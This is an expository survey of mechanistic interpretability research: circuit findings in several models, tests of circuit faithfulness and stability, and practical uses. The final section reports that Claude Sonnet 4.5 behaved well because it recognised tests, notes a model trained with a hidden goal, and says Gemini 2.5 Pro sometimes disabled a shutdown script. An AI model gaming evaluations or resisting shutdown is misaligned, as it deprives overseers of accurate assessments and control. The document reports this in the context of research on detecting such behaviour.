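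They then applied the unembedding to each attention layer's output at the last token. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the top token in at least one layer was the model's final answer. That answer had ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the attention layers were selecting one property from many. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights alone linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. This suggests that attention heads also store some facts, whereas Meng and colleagues had located facts in the MLPs.

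The account is incomplete because in almost a third of the prompts no attention layer produced the answer, and MLP layers produced it in only some of these. The experiments also cannot rule out that information about the subject had reached other positions before the blocked layers.

### Two facts in one step

Some questions require a model to combine facts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" without writing the name of the state. It might retrieve Texas internally and then look up its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

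The attribution graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital left the Texas features active, and the model gave answers that were not capitals.

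The team then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have responded this way. For places other than US states, the team sometimes had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer.

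Lindsey and colleagues, in a joint review with other research groups, describe a later replication in Gemma-2 2B that also found Texas features between Dallas and Austin, along with paths directly from Dallas to Austin. The California experiment shows that the intermediate step can determine the answer, but it does not measure how much the direct paths normally contribute. The team found attribution graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the published cases are selected successes.

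### Multiple choice in a model with 70 billion parameters

Most of the circuits described so far came from models much smaller than Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tried the standard steps on this model, using questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with four options labelled A to D. To answer, a model must know which option is right and find its letter. Only the largest Chinchilla model could find the letter.

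| Model | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

Lieberum and colleagues studied how the 70B model goes from the correct answer to its letter. For direct logit attribution, they took each component's contribution to the correct letter's logit and subtracted its average contribution to all four letters. Just 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. They then patched these components' activations from one question into a run on another question with a different correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

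Individual components were harder to explain. The two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects under patching. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that later layers weaken logits that are already too high, but they did not test this.

They sorted the heads into four loose groups by attention pattern. The most informative were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the right label and raise its logit. At the position of label B, the model has not yet processed the text of option B, so that position cannot record whether the option is right, and the correct letter heads must get this information elsewhere. Earlier heads, mainly head 24.18, attend from the last token to the text of the right answer and write information that shapes the correct letter heads' queries.

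The team compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on the original questions. In that space, the keys for A, B, C and D lay at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each answer pointed towards the matching corner. A natural interpretation is that the query encodes a position in the list, such as "the second item", and the value supplies the letter at that position.

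If so, the heads should work with any set of labels. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between options made no significant difference. With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. Their directions were similar to before, but the effect was weaker, so the heads seem to combine a general sense of position in a list with something specific to A, B, C and D. With the labels 1 to 4, the model did poorly overall and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

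The first steps of the workflow therefore worked well on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small. They took a lot of manual work, though, and the description of what the heads compute was only partly right. The analysis also does not explain how Chinchilla decides which answer is correct.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A model that writes one word at a time could compose a rhyming line by improvising until the last word and then looking for a rhyme. To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

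The attribution graph traced the choice of "rabbit" to the line break before the line, rather than to near the end of the line, where the researchers had expected to find it. At the line break, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also promoted "like", which comes several words before "rabbit", through features that are active before comparisons.

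To test whether the planned word affected the line, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break and activated a "green" feature found in another poem. This made the model likely to end the line with "green". The same intervention at any other token had no effect on the last word. When the model rewrote the whole line, it changed the line's structure to suit the new ending, which would not happen if the features influenced only the final word.

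In a random sample of 25 other poems, activating features for "green" or "rabbit" produced the chosen ending in 70% of cases. When the first line was about a bot named Claude, for instance, the model ended the second with "who tried to be helpful and green". This is good evidence that the model can write towards a word represented at the line break, but weaker evidence about how often it plans without intervention. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder did not capture them or because the model does not always plan.

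How the model represents rhymes is also uncertain. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues reports that models predict a rhyme for "bent" using features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as features for the actual rhyme. The models may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one representation into pieces.

### A classifier for particle collisions

The same methods apply to transformers that do not process language. Rai and Ganguly trained a small transformer with 1.3 million parameters to classify simulated jets, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce. The model has to tell top-quark jets apart from jets produced by lighter quarks and gluons. It reached an AUC of 0.979, which means it scores a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind 97.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

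The logit lens and linear classifiers trained separately at each depth gave opposite impressions of where the model makes its decision.

| Depth | Logit lens | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.575 | 0.918 |
| After layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| After layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| After layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| After layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| After the first output block | 0.973 | 0.976 |

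The classifiers could already detect the decision after layer 1, although the lens shows it appearing suddenly in the output block. So the output block mainly converts the information into a form the model's final layer can use. The tuned lens addresses this mismatch in language models.

Zero ablation identified six of the 16 heads in the first four layers. With the other ten removed, the AUC was 0.953, which Rai and Ganguly report as 97.3% of the original. Measured from chance (0.5) instead of zero, the figure is about 95%. Of 200 random sets of six heads they also tested, eight sets did at least as well. A high score for a small set of heads is therefore only moderate evidence that the model relies on that particular set.

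The patching results are harder to interpret. Rai and Ganguly created counterfactuals by replacing a jet's particles with those of another jet. The average logit difference was 0.021 on the original jets and 0.089 on the altered ones. Patching scores are divided by the original average minus the altered one, which is −0.068. The most important head scored +4.25, so restoring its original output lowered the logit difference by about 0.29. Rai and Ganguly use the signs of these scores to help label heads as sources, relays and readouts of information. The signs stayed the same when they exchanged whole jets, but a score with such a small denominator is a weak basis for the labels.

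Rai and Ganguly also asked what physics the model had learned. A top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W boson decays into two more quarks, so the jet has three cores. Probes, which here are linear classifiers and regressions, recovered measures of two-core structure from the residual stream better than measures of three-core structure. Rai and Ganguly infer that the model mostly detects the W boson. The residual stream contains this information, but the model may not use it for the decision.

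### Instructions to a robot

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined how the instruction affects the movements in two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both start from random numbers and turn them into a sequence of movements step by step. If $x_0$ is the random starting point and $x_1$ the sequence from a human demonstration, training uses intermediate points

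$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and the model has to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$. There is no next token and so no logit difference. The metric was instead the squared error of the predicted direction.

The counterfactual prompts covered 10,000 moments sampled from ten household-style tasks and changed only the instruction. Some used a synonym or a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple". Others reversed a direction, named an object missing from the scene or left the instruction blank. Wulff and Cangelosi estimated the effect of each layer with attribution patching, then used activation patching to check the layers with the largest estimated effects.

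Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and blank instructions, but comparatively little to more general words or missing objects. When an instruction names an object that isn't there, the models may rely on the camera images instead. Some of the reaction to blank instructions may occur because the input is unusual.

In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated in early layers and rose and fell at regular intervals, matching the layers where the model reads the instruction. In π0.5, they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between these patterns and the models' designs as a hypothesis, because the models also differ in other ways. Attribution patching agreed closely with activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so its results had to be checked against activation patching.

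These experiments identify important layers, but not a circuit of heads or features. They also compare each prediction with the original demonstration, so they measure whether the instruction matters, but not whether the model interprets it correctly. If the instruction is changed from "left" to "right", a robot that correctly moves right still has a large measured error.

### Components that recur

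In the name task, the number tasks, factual recall and multiple choice, attention heads bring information to the last token before the model answers. The tasks share this step partly because only attention can move information between positions in a transformer.

Reuse of components across tasks is more informative when the architecture doesn't require it. Lieberum and colleagues gave Chinchilla artificial multiple-choice questions in which it only had to pick the option that matched a given word fragment. Although these questions needed no factual knowledge, Chinchilla answered them with largely the same components it used on MMLU, including the correct letter heads.

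In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lookup feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of an observation period. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", lookup features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9 but also provided an intermediate step in the multiplication that leads to 27. Other features that respond to the type of expression helped determine which result the model gave.

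Lindsey and colleagues found similar reuse across languages. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. When the team replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms found on an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. They had to set the new features to six times their normal strength, so the result is stronger evidence that the languages share a mechanism than of how that mechanism normally works.

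To measure more broadly how much languages share features, they compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was largest in the middle layers and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Chinchilla's two smaller versions could not match answers to letters at all. Lieberum and colleagues think this is probably because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task needs a large network.

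Separate training runs can also produce similar circuits. Rai and Ganguly trained their jet classifier from five random starting points and found a consistent ranking of heads by importance. But in the name task, the number of heads needed to control the answer varied between runs, so agreement in one small classifier doesn't guarantee agreement in language models.

Some methods also work on models without comparable parts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model without attention heads. ROME needs only a matrix that turns keys into values, and Mamba's layers contain several candidates. As in GPT-J, a successful edit to one of them would not show that the fact was stored there.

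## Testing a circuit diagram

A circuit diagram combines several claims. For the name task, Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads perform the task, that certain heads feed certain others, that each class of head has a particular role and that the other attention heads don't matter. They obtained their main score, 87%, by mean-ablating every head outside the circuit. Only some errors in a diagram would noticeably lower a score of this kind.

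| Error in the diagram | Effect on the score | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A head the model needs is missing | Falls | The score itself |
| A backup for an included head is missing | Little or none | Completeness: removing the same heads from the circuit and the model |
| An included head does nothing | Little or none | Minimality: removing heads from the circuit |
| A connection between two included heads is wrong | None | Ablating edges instead of whole heads |
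| A head has the wrong role | None | Causal scrubbing |

Mislabeling a head's function has no effect on the result because the ablation uses only the list of heads and positions. Wang and colleagues could have swapped the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition" and still measured 87%.

### Causal scrubbing: a test of the stated roles

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test of what each part of a circuit does as well as how the parts connect. The researcher writes the explanation as a small program and matches each step to a part of the model. If the explanation is right, the researcher should be able to replace a part's activation with its activation on any other input that gives the matching step the same value. Anything the explanation treats as irrelevant can be replaced with its value on a random input. The test makes all these replacements together and measures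 how well the model still performs.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second and D combines their results, while component C and the third number don't matter. To test this on (5, 6, 7), the algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. For D, choose another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
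2. For A, choose a first number that is also above 3, like the 8, and draw the other two numbers at random.
3. For B, choose a second number that is also 3 or less, like the 0, and draw the other two at random.
4. For C, use any input.
5. Run D on the resulting activations and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the explanation is correct, the model still outputs "yes". Suppose A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 5. The algorithm might replace the 8 with a 4, because they are equivalent under the explanation, and the model would then output "no". Ablating everything except A, B and D would not reveal this mistake.

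Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers proposed that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative. They measured

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

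where $L$ is the loss and "shuffled" means that the right answers have been assigned to strings at random. The explanation recovered 88% when it specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it did so for the third head, and 72% when it did so for all three. More detail permits more replacements, so the final version had more chances to fail.

The scale makes 72% look better than it is. The intact model had a loss of 0.0003 and the scrubbed model 1.22. A model that always gave the overall frequency of balanced strings as its probability would have a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model's loss was higher partly because it remained very confident when it was wrong. It still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

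The standard account of induction heads recovered 35% of performance in a two-layer model. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding routes through first-layer heads, including three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also found, using path patching, that the standard account leaves out routes of this kind.

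A false explanation can still pass the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test allows the same swaps for both and cannot show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score better by omitting heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Scrubbing those heads improves performance, which can hide the loss from other missing parts. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add details to the explanation to expose such gaps.

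Causal scrubbing requires two values to be exactly equal before it swaps them, so it does not suit continuous quantities like the carry potential in addition. Geiger (2025) places causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis within a broader theory called causal abstraction, and uses a graded notion of faithfulness.

### One circuit, many scores

Most researchers still test circuits by ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the name circuit, changing one part of Wang and colleagues' method at a time.

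| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of heads | Higher |
| Use values from single counterfactual prompts instead of means | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions specified in the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the means from more counterfactual prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

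Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The second change had a statistically significant effect when Miller and colleagues ablated heads, but not when they ablated edges. They were most concerned about edge ablation at the specified positions, which gave a median score well above 100%. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so this version of the test matches their hypothesis best.

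The last row concerns only whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the model's average of 2.25 gives 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the name circuit's scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues worry that the circuit matches the model on average only because scores that are far too high offset others that are far too low.

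Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider most of this variation harmless. Faithfulness is a ratio, so a small difference between circuit and model becomes a large percentage when the model barely responds to the change of prompt. In their experiments, the worst scores mostly came from such prompts, where the difference itself tended to be small. Importance was also spread over more edges on these prompts, so a circuit of fixed size captured less of the total. This explains the extreme values well, but Wu and colleagues studied circuits found by automated search, so the variation in the hand-made name circuit may have other causes too.

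The choice of ablation also changes what the circuit has to do. Under zero ablation, it must include the components that make the model produce a name, whereas mean ablation over similar sentences tests only the choice between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a task requires specifying the ablation and the metric as well as the prompts. A score of 87% is therefore informative only with a description of the test, and comparing it with a score from another study can be misleading.

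### Statistical tests of six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used three tests of statistical significance instead of judging whether a circuit's score was high enough.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the full model on a prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the circuit passes unless there is significant evidence against

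$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1 .$$

In the independence test, the researchers knock out the circuit and run the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The effect of removing edge $e$ from circuit $C$ is

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C) - s(C \text{ without } e)\,\big|,$$

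where $s$ is the score on a prompt. Even a useless edge may have a small effect, so Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured what happened when they removed an edge from one of those. An edge in the circuit counts as unnecessary if its effect does not stand out from these.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled model that reverses a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
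| Compiled model that computes the proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Argument names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The first two circuits come from networks that researchers built from known programs, and the induction and Python circuits come from small transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the name circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

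Some of these failures are more serious than others. The equivalence test ignores the size of a difference. A circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail, while one that was five points too high on half the prompts and five points too low on the other half would pass. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so connections to the name circuit's backup heads can look unnecessary while the name movers are working. The independence failures are more informative because they show that task information remains outside the two GPT-2 circuits.

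Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the test did not detect a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss real problems.

Two less demanding tests compare the circuits with random ones. The name and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. For all four circuits in trained models, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model. So the circuits contain important parts of the mechanism, though none matches the idealised description.

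The knockout results also revealed a problem with counterfactual replacement. For the name and greater-than tasks, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found the same reversal when they noised heads in the name task. It did not occur with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

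### Whether the same search finds the same circuit twice

The tests so far take one circuit as given. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked how much that circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They made 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search again on each version. The search method was EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of edges from averaged gradients. They measured the overlap between two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ by the Jaccard index:

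$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

If two ten-edge circuits share seven edges, they have 13 distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. The average overlap in the experiment was 0.561. The table shows the average for each model and task, with the circuit error in brackets. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

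| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.34 (0.69) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.69 (0.75) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.33 (0.21) |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the subject-verb agreement task in GPT-2 small reached it.

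They conclude that stability is worse in larger models, but many of the Llama circuits were poor. On the name task, those circuits failed to match the model on about two thirds of the prompts. They were also very small. Across all three tasks, searches with different settings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct returned between 3 and 33 edges, and replacing one edge in a circuit that small changes the overlap a lot. The greater-than results are stronger evidence of instability, because those circuits matched the model on about 79% of prompts and still overlapped by only 0.33 to 0.42.

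Surprisingly, new datasets gave more stable circuits than resampled ones. The average overlap was 0.790 with new datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the error on the name task was 0.15 with new datasets and 0.66 after resampling. Random variation in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two conditions may differ in some other way.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, without gradient estimates. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. With the simpler gradient method, EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. The search then applies a cut-off to the scores, so a small change in an edge's score can decide whether the edge enters the circuit.

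Some edges recur even when the settings used to find a circuit change. Among 330 greater-than circuits found in GPT-2 small with various settings, 92% included the connection from MLP 10 to the output, and 89% included the connection from MLP 9 to MLP 10. Hanna and colleagues had identified both layers as important when they found the circuit by hand. An analyst can therefore be more confident in these recurring edges than in the complete list of edges.

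### A better estimator, and separate circuits for separate templates

Wu and colleagues trace some of the variation to the way EAP-IG combines gradients. An activation inside the model may hardly change during one step between the prompts and change a great deal in the next, but EAP-IG gives the gradients at all steps equal weight. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves:

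$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation after step $k$ and $g^k$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to it.

Suppose two activations contribute separately to the metric. The first moves from 0 to 1 as $t^3$, where $t$ is the proportion of the path covered, and contributes its square. The second also moves from 0 to 1 and contributes 0.8 times its value. Patching them gives effects of 1 and 0.8. With many small steps, EAP-IG scores the first at $\int_0^1 2t^3\,dt = 0.5$ and the second at 0.8, so it ranks them in the wrong order. CEAP scores the first at $\int_0^1 2t^3 \cdot 3t^2\,dt = 1$ and the second at 0.8, which is the correct order. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks activations correctly when their contributions add up. Real networks also combine activations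 in other ways, so the proof does not guarantee correct rankings for them.

They compared the methods on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and searched for circuits separately for each sentence template. CEAP's circuits from different sets overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful. This supports the new estimator, but the experiment did not include the Llama models whose circuits varied most.

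Separating the templates matters because the model may use different circuits for them. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates in the name and greater-than tasks. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap for paraphrases, but their result is not directly comparable because they averaged scores over whole datasets before choosing a circuit.

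A circuit averaged over templates may therefore describe a mixture of mechanisms. Restricting the analysis to one template makes the result more stable but narrows the claim. Training models to have few nonzero weights increased the overlap between the circuits for different templates, but it also increased the overlap between those for unrelated tasks by a similar amount, so the model may just have been reusing the same components for more purposes.

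### Several explanations can pass the same tests

More data can reduce sampling error, but it won't help if several explanations fit equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and three co-authors found that many incompatible circuits and algorithms in small networks passed the same tests.

This can happen in a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is on. The network has four hidden units and outputs $\tfrac12(h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - h_4)$, which counts as "yes" if it is above 0.25.

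| $a, b$ | $h_1$: $a$ without $b$ | $h_2$: $b$ without $a$ | $h_3$: either | $h_4$: both | Output | $h_1, h_2$ only | $h_3, h_4$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair gives the right answer on every input when the other two units are set to zero, and removing a unit from either pair causes at least one error. The circuits share no units and use different methods. The first detects each acceptable combination of inputs, while the second detects that at least one input is on and excludes the case where both are. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would show that each circuit omits part of the network, but a search that stops at the first small, accurate circuit would find only one of them.

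Méloux and colleagues' experiments include a similar case in a real model. Two searches for the greater-than circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct returned circuits with errors of 0.19 and 0.20. One had 28 edges and the other 10, and their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three. This is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, because noisy estimates could also produce such different circuits.

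One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Sharkey and colleagues' practical standard is whether it lets people predict or control the model. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, wrote in a later review on its page that he considers highly faithful explanations of realistic models infeasible. He recommends instead judging methods that use a model's internals by their performance on practical tasks. A commenter replied that explanations of modular arithmetic in small models had held up well under causal scrubbing.

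How well the reply works depends on what the circuit is used for. In the small network, either circuit predicts all four answers, and setting $h_1$ to 1 is enough to force a "yes". But someone who wants to remove the ability has to find both circuits, because the network still answers correctly after losing either one. Using a circuit to control a model can also fail when the prompt is worded differently. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. A practical test therefore needs prompts that weren't used to find the circuit.

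### Models with known answers, and guarantees

Researchers can check their methods on a model whose mechanism is already known. A program called Tracr produces such models by compiling simple algorithms into transformer weights. Shi and colleagues tested two circuits compiled this way, and both passed all of the main tests, which is some evidence that the tests do not reject correct circuits.

Even when a model's algorithm is known, there may not be a single correct circuit. In the compiled model that computes the proportion of x's, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. Setting the edge's value to zero removes information the head needs, so the edge counts as part of the circuit under that ablation. It does not count if the ablation instead substitutes the value from another prompt, because the two values are identical.

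The ACDC researchers replaced activations with values from other prompts in their three search methods, but judged the results against the circuit required under zero ablation, and by that standard the methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit required when activations are replaced with values from other prompts, and adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

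Compiled models are tiny and contain only the steps their programmers wrote, so they don't test whether a method works on ordinary models, which have backups and shared components. Training a network to follow a known circuit, as Mueller and colleagues did for the name task, is closer to ordinary training.

All these tests measure performance on particular prompts. A certified circuit would come with a guarantee for every prompt in a stated set $P$:

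$$\max_{p \in P}\, |M(p) - C(p)| \le \epsilon,$$

where $M$ and $C$ are the outputs of the model and the circuit. For sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, there are only 10,000 prompts, so a researcher can check them all. For larger sets, random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If the circuit stays within $\epsilon$ on 3,000 independently drawn prompts, the researcher can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 0.1% of prompts from the same source. Ruling out failures completely without checking every prompt requires a proof about how the network's layers respond to the whole set.

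Such a proof would apply only to the chosen prompts, metric and ablation. It also would not settle which circuit to draw in the four-unit network, because one could prove that both two-unit circuits always give the right answer.

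## Using circuit findings, and leaving the analysis to AI agents

In a few documented cases, circuit analyses have helped people predict or control a model's behavior, but researchers have rarely checked whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

### What the findings have made possible

Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that GPT-2 small would make more mistakes on prompts that repeat both names. Direct attribution traced many of the model's errors on acronyms to one attention head. Neither case shows that a circuit can predict failures that ordinary testing would miss.

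The evidence on editing is also mixed. Researchers can change a model's stored facts by editing the layers that causal tracing picks out, but editing other layers works about as well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an edit based on a single attribution graph. The team told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that this sounded like a problem for grown-ups. Without the instruction, it answered correctly. In the graph, "preschool student" activated features for young children and for role-playing as a child, and these strengthened features for not knowing an answer.

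One of the features was active on examples of a child speaking. When the team steered the model with it on an ordinary prompt, the model answered "How old are you?" with "I'm 5 years old!" A second feature, for problems that are hard to solve, was inactive when the "preschool student" was asked for the square root of 25 and answered. Activating this feature made a refusal more likely. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary and did not compare them with a simpler method. An instruction in the prompt can also make the model talk like a child, as it did in this experiment.

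Samuel Marks and colleagues used their sparse feature circuits to remove a classifier's reliance on gender when predicting people's professions from short biographies. They ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task, and the classifier generalised better. Training on examples in which gender and profession are unrelated would be simpler, but such examples are not always available.

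For investigating a model before release, the best-known case did not depend on a circuit. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran:

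$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{user}}, \qquad x' = x - \alpha v .$$

Here $x$ is the activation they changed and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which take far more work to train, did no better than this steering vector. The vector might also have contained concepts related to misconduct and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team doubts this happened but thinks it is important to check.

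### How much to invest in full explanations

In the same post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed for complete reverse engineering, partly because it had spent months in 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations without learning whether they were useful. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that the team learned much more once it tried to use the autoencoders. They were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but performed worse than steering vectors and simple classifiers when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

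The team also sees obstacles to the original goal. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Current models work through long chains of reasoning and use external tools, so a single next-token prediction captures little of what they do.

Google DeepMind's team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests, run on current models, that track a longer-term goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, one proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. A proxy task can also test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

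The team advises starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. It did this to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving a series of maths problems. The written reasoning suggested the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

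Some of these arguments had already appeared in an August 2025 joint review by Lindsey and colleagues, including Nanda. They compared interpretability to biology, where researchers use different models for molecules, organs and ecosystems. They argued that existing tools, though imperfect, are good enough to answer many important questions, and that more researchers should start using them. They gave attribution graphs a larger role as a source of hypotheses than the December post does.

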